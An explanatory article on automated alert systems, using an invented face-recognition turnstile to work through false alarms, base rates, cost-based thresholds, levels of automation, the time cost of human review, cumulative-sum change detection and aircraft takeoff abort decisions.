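# Automated Alerts and Automatic Responses: False Alarms, Human Delay and Who Decides

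## From alert to action: how an automated alert system works

An automated alert system measures something, turns the measurement into a score for some threat, and signals when the score passes a set limit. Police forces use such systems to find wanted people in a crowd, and schools use them to detect weapons at the door. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, grid operators to cut off failing lines, and earthquake agencies to send warnings seconds before the shaking arrives. Someone also has to decide in advance what happens after the signal. The system may act by itself, by locking a door or stopping a market, or it may wait until a person has checked the alert. An automatic response to a false alarm harms people who posed no threat, but waiting for a person gives a real threat more time to do damage.

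### One alert at one gate

In this invented example, the owner of an office building keeps a watchlist of photographs of people he has banned. A camera covers the lobby entrance, twelve metres before a row of turnstiles. Visitors take about ten seconds to reach the turnstiles and another twenty to reach the lifts. A guard with a screen sits at a desk to one side and has other work to do. A man on the watchlist walks in.

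The camera is the sensor, and errors can already occur at this stage. Only part of what it films is sharp and close enough for face recognition. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), official guidance for police in England and Wales on live face recognition, calls this part the "zone of recognition" and says that even inside it, glare, dim light, rain, a head covering, a cigarette or a glance at the floor can spoil the result. If the man looks down at his phone for those few steps, the rest of the chain may never start.

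Software then converts his face into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares it with the template of each photograph on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score rather than a yes or no. The score can be misleadingly low for the banned man if his photograph is old, or misleadingly high for a stranger who resembles him.

The threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. It is the score above which the system raises an alert, and somebody chose it before any of today's visitors arrived. A low threshold catches more banned people and also more strangers; a high one spares the strangers and lets more banned people through. (The best setting follows from a formula that weighs the cost of each error against how common threats are.)

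If the man's score is above the threshold, an alert appears on the guard's screen. Police measure the average time from when a person on the watchlist passes the camera to when the alert appears, and call it recognition time. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) warns that acting on an alert always takes longer than the recognition time, because somebody still has to assess the alert and pass it on. This applies to any system with a person in it.

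That assessment is the human review, a person's check of the alert before the response. Security engineers count it as part of detection. *Introduction to Alarm Assessment* (Furgal, 2008), a training module from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, states that "detection is not complete without assessment", so an alarm does not count as a detection until an operator has found its cause. Furgal also gives the usual reason for leaving the first signal to sensors and the assessment to people. People who simply watch a screen are poor at noticing intruders, but they assess well once an alarm shows them where to look. He puts their chance of noticing an intruder at 10 to 20 percent, a rule of thumb for which he cites no test.

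How well a guard can assess an alarm depends on what the guard can see. Sandia National Laboratories' *Alarm Assessment* (2012), a later course on the same subject, gives rough figures for the image resolution needed. Two or three pixels for every 30 centimetres of the scene are enough to show that something is there. An operator needs six to nine to tell a real alarm from a nuisance, and ten to sixteen to recognise who it is. The course also describes electronic equipment as fairly consistent and human assessment as variable, so two guards may judge the same picture differently. If the picture fails, someone has to go and look in person.

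Much of the lost time goes here. Bandlow, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of False and Nuisance Alarms on the Design Optimization*, built a mathematical model of a fenced site with sensors, guards and an intruder. In their model an operator's time for one alarm is a sum:

time per alarm = assessment + switching from other work + delay from distrust

They put assessment at 45 seconds and switching at one second. The last term is the time an operator hesitates after seeing too many false alarms, and it rises from zero to 10 and then 20 seconds as alarms become more frequent. They assumed all of these values because they had no data from working operators. Time spent waiting in the queue is added to the sum. If alarms arrive at random and one operator needs 45 seconds for each, their formula gives an average wait of about 23 seconds at 40 alarms an hour and nearly three and a half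 minutes at 72. At 80 an hour, the operator has no spare time and the queue never clears.

A site with hundreds of sensors can produce such numbers, though a lobby with one camera rarely will. In one design that Bandlow and colleagues tried, with 272 sensors and a single operator, the most sensitive setting reduced the chance of stopping the intruder to zero, because the sensors picked up more than the operator could get to.

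Back in the lobby, the guard compares the two faces, agrees with the match and presses a button that locks a turnstile. This response has its own delay (the motor, or the guard's walk across the floor) and its own error, because people move and the lock may close on whoever has stepped up to the turnstile in the meantime. The last step is cancellation. If the alert was wrong, somebody has to notice, have the authority to release the lock, and do it. The harm to the person wrongly stopped lasts until then, so a slow cancellation can do more harm than the original mistake, though a hasty one can let a banned man go.

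All these delays use up part of the decision window, the time after an alert during which a response still helps. Bandlow and colleagues mark four points on a timeline: the first alarm, the end of the assessment, when guards interrupt the intruder, and when the intruder finishes. A response helps only if the guards interrupt the intruder before the intruder finishes. At the gate, the window depends on the response. Locking the turnstile helps for about ten seconds after the alert, and sending the guard to the lifts helps for about thirty. A guard who took the model's 45 seconds to decide would miss both windows, though comparing two photographs may well take less time.

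Automatic responses can also set off a cascade, a chain in which one response creates the conditions that trigger the next. Suppose the locked turnstile holds up the morning crowd, a second sensor raises an alert for dangerous crowding, and the building's software closes the street doors. Each rule was sensible and each device worked, so no single step was at fault. The whole chain can finish before the guard notices.

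### Four outcomes

Each person who passes the camera is either on the watchlist or not, and either triggers an alert or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose that 10,000 people walk through over several weeks, ten of them on the watchlist, and that the gate performs like the worked example in the police guidance. It then correctly alerts for nine of the ten people on the list and gives one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass.

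| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | Correct alert: 9 | Miss: 1 |
| Not on the watchlist | False alarm: 10 | Correct silence: 9,980 |

The base rate is the share of cases in which a threat is really present, here ten in 10,000, or 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, here nine out of 19, or a little under half. Both are easy to confuse with the equipment's error rates, but precision can change even when those rates stay the same. If only one person in 10,000 is on the watchlist and the camera, software and threshold are unchanged, the gate still produces about ten false alarms but now less than one correct alert on average. Precision drops to about 8 percent. The guard, who sees only alerts, will find that eleven in twelve are wrong and may conclude that the system is broken. The false alert rate in this example, one per 1,000 passers-by, is the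 rate that the College of Policing says forces should not exceed in most deployments.

The table covers only what the equipment does, and the guard can still change the result. If the guard dismisses a correct alert, the result is a miss, just as if the system had raised no alert. If the guard spots a false alarm in time, it takes up a few seconds of the guard's attention and the stranger never hears about it. For this reason, the College of Policing treats accuracy as depending on the technology and the human decision together.

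### Who acts

So far the guard has pressed the button. Engineers have a standard way to describe the alternatives, a scale of ten levels of automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) devised it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people at the surface control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the scale in the simplified wording that Sheridan later adopted. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto and then acts. At level 7 it acts and always informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only when its program calls for it. At level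 10 it acts without regard to the person.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most for alerts. At Level 5, called approval mode, the system acts only if a person agrees. At the gate, the screen shows the two faces and the turnstile stays open until the guard presses "lock". The US Navy's Aegis ship-defence system has a similar setting, in which it prepares a weapon automatically but an operator has to press the fire button.

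In veto mode (level 6), the system acts after a set time unless a person stops it. The screen shows the same two faces with a countdown of, say, eight seconds, and the turnstile locks at zero unless the guard presses "cancel". Inagaki puts the automatic ground-collision avoidance of combat aircraft at this level. The computer warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and performs the manoeuvre.

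Under level 7, the turnstile locks as soon as the score passes the threshold, and the guard then sees this on the screen. The guard still has the override, a person's power to stop or reverse an automatic response. An override is useful only while the response can still be stopped or reversed. The guard can unlock a turnstile, but no operator can call back a shell that a ship's gun has already fired. Aegis also has a fully automatic setting for attacks that leave the crew too little time to complete the necessary actions.

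The difference between approval and veto is clearest when the guard is away from the desk. Approval mode then lets in both the banned man and the stranger who resembles him, while veto mode locks the turnstile on both. By choosing a mode, the designer also chooses whether an unanswered alert wrongly admits the banned man or wrongly stops the stranger. Inagaki draws the line of authority at the same point, with the human keeping the final say up to level 5 and the computer allowed to act without it from level 6 upward.

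That line is less firm in practice than on the scale. A guard who has eight seconds to object but needs fifteen to compare two faces can't make an informed veto, so the gate in effect works at level 7, whatever level its manual gives. An approval system can also become automatic in practice if the guard presses "lock" at every alert without looking. The levels describe what the equipment permits, not how people use it, and they don't determine which level a designer should choose. Sheridan came to doubt that anyone could turn that choice into a science. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as calling it possibly "an unachievable objective" and expecting designers to go on relying mostly on experience and trial and error.

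### How sensitive, and who may act

Complaints about alert systems often confuse how sensitive the alert should be, which depends on the threshold, with who may act on it, which depends on the mode. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of any such system into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. This is a reason to treat the two questions separately, since the threshold is part of the analysis, while approval and veto are part of choosing an action. A committee of the US National Research Council used the distinction when it discussed air traffic control. In the account that Inagaki quotes, the members wanted gathering and analysis highly automated and most decisions left to human controllers.

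The gate's owner chooses how high to set the alert threshold and whether the turnstile locks by itself or waits for the guard's approval. If he sets a low threshold and requires approval, the system flags many faces but locks out few people. He can also set a high threshold and let the turnstile lock by itself, which produces few alerts and an immediate response to each. Or he can use two thresholds, with a lower score to call the guard and a higher one to lock the turnstile. If strangers keep getting stuck, either the threshold or the automatic lock may be at fault, and putting a human in charge fixes only the automatic lock.

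These settings affect each other. A low threshold sends the guard more alerts, most of them false, which leads to the queue and the distrust in Bandlow's model. A guard who no longer believes the alerts is a weak safeguard in any mode. But a designer can change which alerts reach a person, and when, without changing that person's authority. On some airliners, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or some 25 seconds have passed since it reached the speed at which the pilots must commit to flying. The pilots still decide what to do about the fire, but they don't hear the bell during the seconds when it would do the most harm.

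### Kinds of evidence

Tests with known faces can show how often a camera and its software make mistakes, but not what the guard does next. Experiments on reviewers can show whether a change in the set-up makes people judge better or worse, though the tasks are often artificial. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, accept that models of this kind may not describe what people do in complex systems. Direct comparisons of automatic and human responses come closest to answering who should act, provided both faced the same kind of alert. Mathematical models and simulations show what follows from their assumptions. Records of market halts and power cuts document real consequences, but they can't show what would have happened if the system had waited for a person. Case reports can establish what happened and in what order, but almost never how often such events happen.

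## Setting the threshold: error rates, base rates and costs

Signal detection theory is the standard way to reason about where to set a threshold. Engineers developed it for radar during the Second World War, and doctors, psychologists and security agencies later adopted it. The theory applies wherever threats tend to score higher than harmless cases but the two groups' scores overlap.

### Overlapping scores

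Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye, to illustrate the overlap. In their drawing, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units and diseased eyes between 10 and 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either group. A doctor who treats every eye at 30 or above will treat some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones.

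The hit rate is the share of threats that raise an alert, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A strict threshold sits at the bottom left, where both rates are close to zero, and a lenient one at the top right, where both are close to 100 percent. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast screening. If a clinic follows up every mammogram that suggests at least a 5 percent chance of cancer, it finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. If it lowers the threshold to 2 percent, with the same equipment and radiologists, it finds 95 and wrongly alarms 50.

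To reduce both errors at once, the clinic needs a better detector, one whose two humps lie further apart. Swets and colleagues describe an experiment that achieved this. Six general radiologists read a set of mammograms unaided. Months later they read them again with a checklist of visual features and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. At a threshold typical of clinical practice, the unaided readers found 67 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the harmless abnormalities. With the aid they could find 80 percent at the same false alarm rate, or go on finding 67 percent and wrongly flag only 8 percent. The choice between those two is again a choice of threshold. (A second sensor that must agree with the first can also separate the humps, if the two don't make the same mistakes.)

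The usual measure of a detector is the distance between the centres of the humps, in standard deviations. Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, calculated the error rates for different distances when threats and harmless cases are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad. With the best threshold, a detector gets about 31 percent of each group wrong at a distance of 1, 16 percent at 2 and 7 percent at 3. Reducing errors to 1 percent requires a distance of more than 4.5. They also list published values for familiar tests. Eyewitnesses identifying a face score about 0.8 and lie detectors between 1.5 and 2.7, and values of 3 or more are rare.

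### When an alert justifies a response

The curve shows which combinations of errors a detector can offer. Choosing among them takes a judgement of how bad each error is. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and p the probability that a threat is really present once the alert has come in. If the system acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average acting costs (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the average cost is pM. Acting is cheaper when

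pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/100, and the system should act on anything above a 1 percent chance. Ninety-nine false alarms together are exactly as bad as one miss, so this threshold is justified even though up to 99 of every 100 responses will hit somebody harmless.

The formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that the response works. If a locked door stops only half of the attackers, acting saves only half of M, and the threshold in this example rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for the rule among people who build classifiers. Elkan warns that designers can choose sets of costs that make no economic sense. An example in the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, sets the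 cost of missing a bad borrower at five times that of a false alarm and mistakenly gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, which is the odds. The formula gives the corresponding probability, 1/6.

A detector produces scores, so a designer also needs the rule in a form that applies to a score. Swets and colleagues give one, which they credit to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often threats produce a given score than harmless cases do. With correct decisions again costing nothing, the best threshold is the score at which

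likelihood ratio = (harmless cases / threats) × (F / M)

This is the same rule with the base rate written out separately. When threats become ten times rarer, the evidence has to be ten times stronger before the system should act, even though neither error has become more or less harmful.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a gate each day and two of them are threats. The gate raises an alert for 90 percent of threats and for one in 1,000 harmless people. On an average day it therefore gives 1.8 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Bayes' rule, the general formula for this calculation, gives the precision as

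(hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

which here is 1.8 / 101.8, or about 1.8 percent.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth acting on every alert from such a gate, because the 1.8 percent chance that an alert is real is above the break-even point of 1 percent. Counting a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 99, acting on every alert leads to about 120 units a day, with 100 from false alarms and about 20 from the 0.2 threats that the gate misses. Ignoring the gate leads to 198.

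The answer depends heavily on F, which depends on what the system does to people. In the table, a miss always costs 99 units, and each response is equally good at stopping a real threat.

| Response to each alert | Cost of one false alarm | Act if the chance of a threat is above | Daily cost of acting on every alert | Daily cost of ignoring every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard asks the person to step aside | 0.1 | 0.1% | 30 | 198 |
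| Turnstile locks | 1 | 1% | 120 | 198 |
| Turnstile locks and police search the person | 2 | 2% | 220 | 198 |
| Whole building locks down | 10 | 9.2% | 1,020 | 198 |

The gate should act on its alerts only if a false alarm costs less than about 1.8 units. Above that, the owner would do better to switch the gate off. The same alert can therefore justify a polite question but not a lockdown, so a designer with several possible actions may want two or three thresholds on one scale, as Swets and colleagues suggest.

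Precision is an average over all alerts, however, and some alerts are much stronger evidence of a threat than others. Suppose that the scores of threats and of harmless people follow bell curves of equal width. A 90 percent hit rate with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless people then implies that the two averages are about 4.4 standard deviations apart, a wider separation than that of any test on Scurich's list. A person whose score only just reaches the threshold has about a 0.1 percent chance of being a threat, a tenth of the chance needed to justify locking the turnstile. Acting on the gate's alerts is worthwhile on average, but the threshold is too low. At the best setting for these costs, the gate would catch 78 percent of threats and give about 15 false alarms a day, and the daily cost would fall from 120 units to about 60. An owner who checks only whether the average alert is worth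 acting on will not notice that the threshold should be higher.

### Rare threats and good detectors

Parasuraman and Hancock, in their chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), used Bayes' rule to design collision warnings for cars. In their method, the designer starts with the highest false alarm rate drivers will tolerate, which sets a minimum threshold. The designer then measures how often collisions actually threaten and raises the threshold until a chosen share of warnings is true.

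They added the later steps because capping the false alarm rate achieves so little by itself. They imagine a detector with a distance of 5 between its humps and a false alarm cap of 0.5 percent, which lets it catch over 99 percent of impending collisions. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, only one warning in six will be true. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, only one warning in 50 will be true, and loosening the threshold to catch 99.9 percent of collisions reduces that to one in 286.

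For a more realistic base rate, they used data from road sensors on a highway in Albuquerque, which had recorded the speed and spacing of 35,689 pairs of vehicles. A simulation based on these data estimated 173 crashes per million stops by the vehicle in front. They calculate that, at that rate, about one in three of the same detector's warnings would be correct. They treat the figure as a first approximation, because the drivers in the data were already braking to avoid trouble.

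Parasuraman and Hancock think at least half of all warnings should be true, and in one example they ask for 80 percent. With one dangerous situation in 1,000, that takes a likelihood ratio of at least 181 at the threshold. Under the cost formula, a threshold that strict is best only if a missed collision is about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would rate the two so close together, so the demand makes sense only if a false warning does more harm than a moment's annoyance. They make the demand because drivers respond late, or not at all, to a system that is usually wrong.

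Axelsson made a similar but better-known argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small organisation whose computers write a million log entries a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten entries. Grouping the entries in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them hostile, the same base rate as at the invented gate.

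With one false alarm per 1,000 events, at most about 2 percent of alarms are true, even if the detector catches every intrusion. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, that detector would have to cut its false alarms to one per 100,000 events. At that lower false alarm rate, catching only 70 percent of intrusions instead of all of them reduces the share of true alarms only from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that its false alarm rate should be judged against the number of intrusions expected.

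He then compared this standard with published tests. Detectors that look for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates far above it, and for several systems his calculation implied that between one alarm in ten and one in 1,000 would be true. Some detectors that look for the known patterns of past attacks came close to the standard. All of these systems are at least 25 years old. He acknowledged that his inputs were weak, since he had guessed the number of intrusions and his model treated every intrusion as the same kind of event. Erbacher and colleagues (2022) returned to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and called on researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

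Axelsson regards a detector with 2 percent precision as useless, whereas the cost rule would have the invented gate act at 1.8 percent. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the conclusions differ because Axelsson assumes that the organisation has a single security officer with other duties, who will stop believing the alarms. He thought such a person would probably not tolerate even half the alarms being false. He based this on studies of industrial plant operators, because nobody had run the experiment with intrusion alarms. Bayes' rule shows that most alarms about rare threats will be false unless the detector is extraordinarily good, but whether the alarms are worth having depends on what each false one costs and who has to deal with it.

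### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds F and M as though one person bore both. At the gate, misses harm the owner and the people inside, while false alarms harm visitors who had no say in the threshold. An owner who counts only his own losses will set it too low. Some visitors may also get more false alarms than others. A man who resembles someone on the watchlist may be stopped every morning, and his fifth stop is probably worse for him than five single stops are for five strangers. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off a subjective value judgement and point out that the one implicit in current airport screening may not be acceptable to everyone it affects.

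Some designers avoid stating how serious each kind of error is by fixing one error rate and accepting whatever the other turns out to be. Scurich and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this when an airport uses a risk score to choose passengers for quicker screening. Suppose the airport allows only 1 percent of the passengers who are not low-risk into the quick lane. If the distance between the peaks of the two groups' score distributions is 1, about 90 percent of low-risk passengers would have to go through slower screening. If the distance is 2, about 62 percent would. By choosing the 1 percent limit, the airport has still made a judgment about how much their time matters, but has left it unstated.

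The inputs also change. If the number of threats at the invented gate falls from two a day to one, precision drops to 0.9 percent and the turnstile should no longer lock on every alert. An owner may be slow to notice such a change. For threats that occur once in several years, there may never be enough cases to measure a base rate. Scurich and colleagues recommend recalculating the threshold for different places and times, but they had no data to estimate how well the actual US risk scores separate passengers. They also found that a misplaced threshold does more harm with a good detector than with a poor one, because a good detector has more accuracy to lose. Even when software reports a probability, according to the scikit-learn example, a designer can take the threshold straight from the costs only if the data are representative and plentiful and the model is calibrated, meaning that about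 10 percent of the cases it rates at 10 percent are positive.

Attackers can learn where the threshold is, so a detector's hit rate can change as they adapt. Axelsson expected intruders to study the patterns that commercial detectors look for and vary their methods. In the largest test he reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. He also repeated burglars' old advice to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

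One defence is to make the response unpredictable. The US Transportation Security Administration, which runs airport screening, selects passengers for the quick lane partly at random instead of using a hard cut-off. A better score makes selection more likely but never certain, so an attacker can't count on it. The randomness also causes more errors of both kinds. In the calculations of Scurich and colleagues, practical amounts of randomness raised the cost of errors by roughly 10 to 30 percent at a distance of 1 between the humps. At a distance of 3, similar amounts could double or triple it. They didn't estimate how many attackers the uncertainty would deter, so their results don't show whether the deterrence justifies the extra errors.

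The formula also treats each alert as a separate event, but reviewers remember earlier alerts, and experiments have measured how much trust they lose after false alarms. If the turnstile locks only when a guard agrees, the result depends on how many alerts the guards check. If they start to dismiss half of them unread after weeks in which 98 percent were false, the gate stops 0.9 threats a day instead of 1.8. At the stricter threshold, they would see about 17 alerts a day instead of 102. If they could then check each one properly and recognised the real threats, they would stop about 1.55 threats a day, more than the 0.9 at the looser threshold, even though the camera would miss more.

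## When waiting for a person is worth the delay

Whether a guard should check each alert before the turnstile locks depends on how many false alarms the guard catches and how much harm the delay causes when the alert is true.

### Person or machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, treat the choice between a person and a machine as a problem of expected value, much as signal detection theory treats the choice of a threshold. Their method needs the chance that each would miss a failure and the chance that each would raise a false alarm. It also needs the base rate and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If correct decisions cost nothing and b is the base rate, the average cost per case is

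b × (miss rate) × M + (1 − b) × (false alarm rate) × F

where M is again the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The designer works this out once with the person's error rates and once with the machine's, and picks the lower figure.

At the hypothetical gate, 100,000 people pass each day, and two of them are threats. A missed threat counts as 99 units of loss and a false alarm as one. The automatic lock results in a loss of about 120 units a day. Suppose a guard without equipment would miss 80 percent of threats but wrongly stop only one in 20,000 harmless people. The loss would then be about 163 units a day, so the lock is better. If there were only one threat a day and both were as accurate as before, the loss would be about 110 units with the lock and 84 with the guard, so the guard would be better.

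None of these inputs is a length of time. The method also compares a person with a machine, but a reviewer works after the machine and adds to its delay.

### What the seconds cost

Let p be the chance that an alert is true, f the share of false alarms that the reviewer lets through (so the turnstile locks anyway), and m the share of true alerts that the reviewer dismisses. D is the extra loss from responding to a real threat after the review instead of at once, and r is the loss from the review itself, such as the guard's time.

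If the system acts at once, false alarms cost (1 − p)F per alert on average. If it waits for the reviewer, some false alarms still get through, true alerts lose time, and a few true alerts lose everything. Review pays when

(1 − p)(1 − f)F > p[(1 − m)D + mM] + r

The left side is the harm that the reviewer prevents. The right side is the harm that the review causes.

At the gate, 1.8 percent of alerts are true, or about 56 false alarms for every true one. Suppose that a guard acts on a tenth of the false alarms, dismisses 2 percent of the true alerts and costs nothing extra. Suppose also that the loss from delay grows evenly, from zero at the alert to a full miss after 60 seconds. For every true alert, the guard then spares 50 strangers, a gain of 50 units. Dismissed true alerts use up about two of those units, and the rest offset a delay of about 30 seconds. Beyond that, the automatic lock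 does less harm, so a guard who needed the 45 seconds that Bandlow and colleagues assumed would make matters worse. If the guard dismisses 20 percent of true alerts, the limit falls to about 23 seconds.

The limit depends even more on what the system does to people. The table keeps the other figures the same and also gives the limit for beating a third option, ignoring the alerts altogether.

| Response to each alert | Cost of one false alarm | Review beats acting at once if it takes less than | Review beats ignoring the alert if it takes less than |
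|---|---|---|---|
| Guard asks the person to step aside | 0.1 | 2 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Turnstile locks | 1 | 30 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Turnstile locks and police search the person | 2 | any time | 53 seconds |
| Whole building locks down | 10 | any time | 26 seconds |

A polite question should follow the alert immediately, because no guard could check a match in two seconds. A lockdown is worth having only if somebody checks the alert first and the check takes less than 26 seconds.

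These limits are too generous to the reviewer, because they compare the guard with a badly set lock. The gate's threshold is too low for automatic locking, and at the best setting the lock's losses would be about 60 units a day instead of 120. To beat that, a guard working with the current threshold would have to finish in about nine seconds. The current threshold is nearly ideal for a gate with a reviewer that fast, since a false alarm that the guard will probably catch does little harm. To judge whether a reviewer is worthwhile, a designer should therefore compare the arrangements with each at its own best threshold.

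Many losses don't grow at a steady rate. When a decision has a hard deadline, such as the moment a visitor reaches the turnstile, the share of reviews that finish too late matters more than the average review time. On the same figures, with a turnstile that locks, human review beats the current automatic lock as long as fewer than about half of the reviews of true alerts finish too late.

The inequality describes approval mode, but it also works for veto mode with different inputs. D then depends on the length of the countdown. The value of f rises, because the turnstile locks on every stranger whose alert the guard doesn't reach in time, and m falls, because the system loses a true alert only if the guard cancels it.

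### Waiting for more evidence

A system can also wait for more readings, rather than for a person, before it raises an alert. This suits threats that persist once they begin, such as a gas leak. Statisticians call the problem quickest change detection. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to quality control in factories. Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. It ignored all earlier measurements, so it could be very slow to detect a small change.

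Page's remedy was the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each reading, the detector adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total. The logarithm is positive if the reading is more typical of the threat and negative if it is more typical of normal conditions. The detector resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alert when it passes the threshold. A long run of slightly odd readings will therefore raise an alert, even though a single one will not.

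Lorden worked out in 1971 how good such a procedure can be. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, explains, he measured false alarms by the average time between them and delay by its worst case. He showed that Page's procedure comes close to the best possible when false alarms are rare, and Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard. The shortest achievable delay, counted in readings, is roughly

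ln(average number of readings between false alarms) / information per reading

The information per reading (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average amount that one reading adds to the logarithmic score once the threat is present. To make false alarms rarer, the designer has to raise the threshold, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

For example, a pressure sensor might give one reading a second, and a leak might shift the average reading by one standard deviation. If the readings follow a bell curve, the information per reading is half the square of the shift, or 0.5. With one false alarm an hour, the delay is ln(3,600) / 0.5, or about 16 seconds. With one a day it is about 23 seconds, and with one a year about 35. The owner can therefore make false alarms nearly 9,000 times rarer by waiting about 18 seconds longer. Weaker signals take much longer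 to detect. If the leak shifts the readings by half as much, every delay is four times as long. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see by looking at the data, and their detector needs around 500 readings to find it.

Waiting for more readings can therefore be a faster way to reduce false alarms than waiting for a reviewer. In the pressure example, going from one false alarm an hour to one a day takes about six more seconds of readings. A reviewer could achieve the same reduction by rejecting 23 of every 24 false alarms, but would be faster only if each review took less than six seconds. With the weakest shift, the same reduction would take more than ten minutes of readings, so a reviewer would probably be faster.

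The formula assumes that each reading adds new evidence. A camera that mistakes a stranger for the banned man in one frame may well do so in the next forty, so extra frames add little. A guard who asks for the stranger's name gets information that isn't in the footage.

Real detectors can also be much slower than the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to software that detects when a language model starts to make things up. He allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimated the information per token at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of ln(100) / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. His learned detectors caught fewer than a third of the errors, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch them. Counting the missed errors raises the delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score,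 which captured less than a quarter of the information in the data. His limit is also rough, because he estimated the information with a simple statistical model that he considers wrong for these data.

### The last seconds before takeoff

On a runway there may be no time for more readings or a careful review. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) describes a mathematical model of a pilot who gets an engine failure alert during the takeoff run. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abort below the decision speed, V1, and from V1 onward should take off and make an emergency landing. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to brake and still stop on the remaining runway. Inagaki notes elsewhere that the crew has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and start slowing down. His chapter in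 Scerbo and Mouloua's volume reports that crews abort about one takeoff in 3,000, and that one abort in 1,000 ends in an overrun accident or incident. In 58 percent of those overruns, the crew had begun the abort above V1.

The model has five steps:

1. A sensor reports an engine failure, and the report may be false.
2. The pilot judges the alert to be true, judges it to be false, or hesitates. Either judgement may be wrong.
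3. A hesitating pilot follows one of two policies: trust the alert and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working.
4. Wrong or late decisions have costs. The aircraft may abort for nothing, take off when it should have stopped and then have to dump fuel and land, or run off the end of the runway.
5. Inagaki compares the expected loss, given an alert, when the computer decides, when a trusting pilot decides and when a distrusting pilot decides.

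Well below V1, putting the pilot in charge never raises the expected loss, even allowing for the pilot's errors and delays. This is probably because the pilot has time to recognise a false alert, and stopping slightly late does little harm. Very close to V1, where neither pilot nor computer could begin to brake in time, the computer should decide. Between these points, the better choice depends on the circumstances, even in the short stretch where only the computer could still brake in time. Inagaki concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

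Giving the computer authority just before V1 protects the aircraft from a late human response. If an engine fails in that last stretch, the computer would always continue the takeoff rather than brake. A pilot who knows the rule to abort for a failure before V1 may try to do so without realising that it is already too late.

A clearer display could help pilots decide without taking authority away from them. An "Engine failure" alert means stop before V1 and go after it, and pilots sometimes make mistakes in working out which to do. According to the model, an explicit "Go" or "Abort" message would make the pilot as good as the computer in the last stretch, though not necessarily just before it. Inagaki and two colleagues tested the idea in a flight simulator in 1999. The message helped people decide correctly, but some aircraft still overran the runway when the human had full authority. Inagaki's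 account doesn't say how many. None overran when the computer could take over to continue the takeoff, but this result is less informative because a takeover at that point removes the chance of a late abort.

Advice such as "Go" or "Abort" during takeoff can quickly go out of date. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, found these messages more effective than the usual engine failure caution, but called them time-fragile because "Abort" can be correct at one moment and dangerous a second later. They argued that this may affect people's trust in the system and their confidence in themselves.

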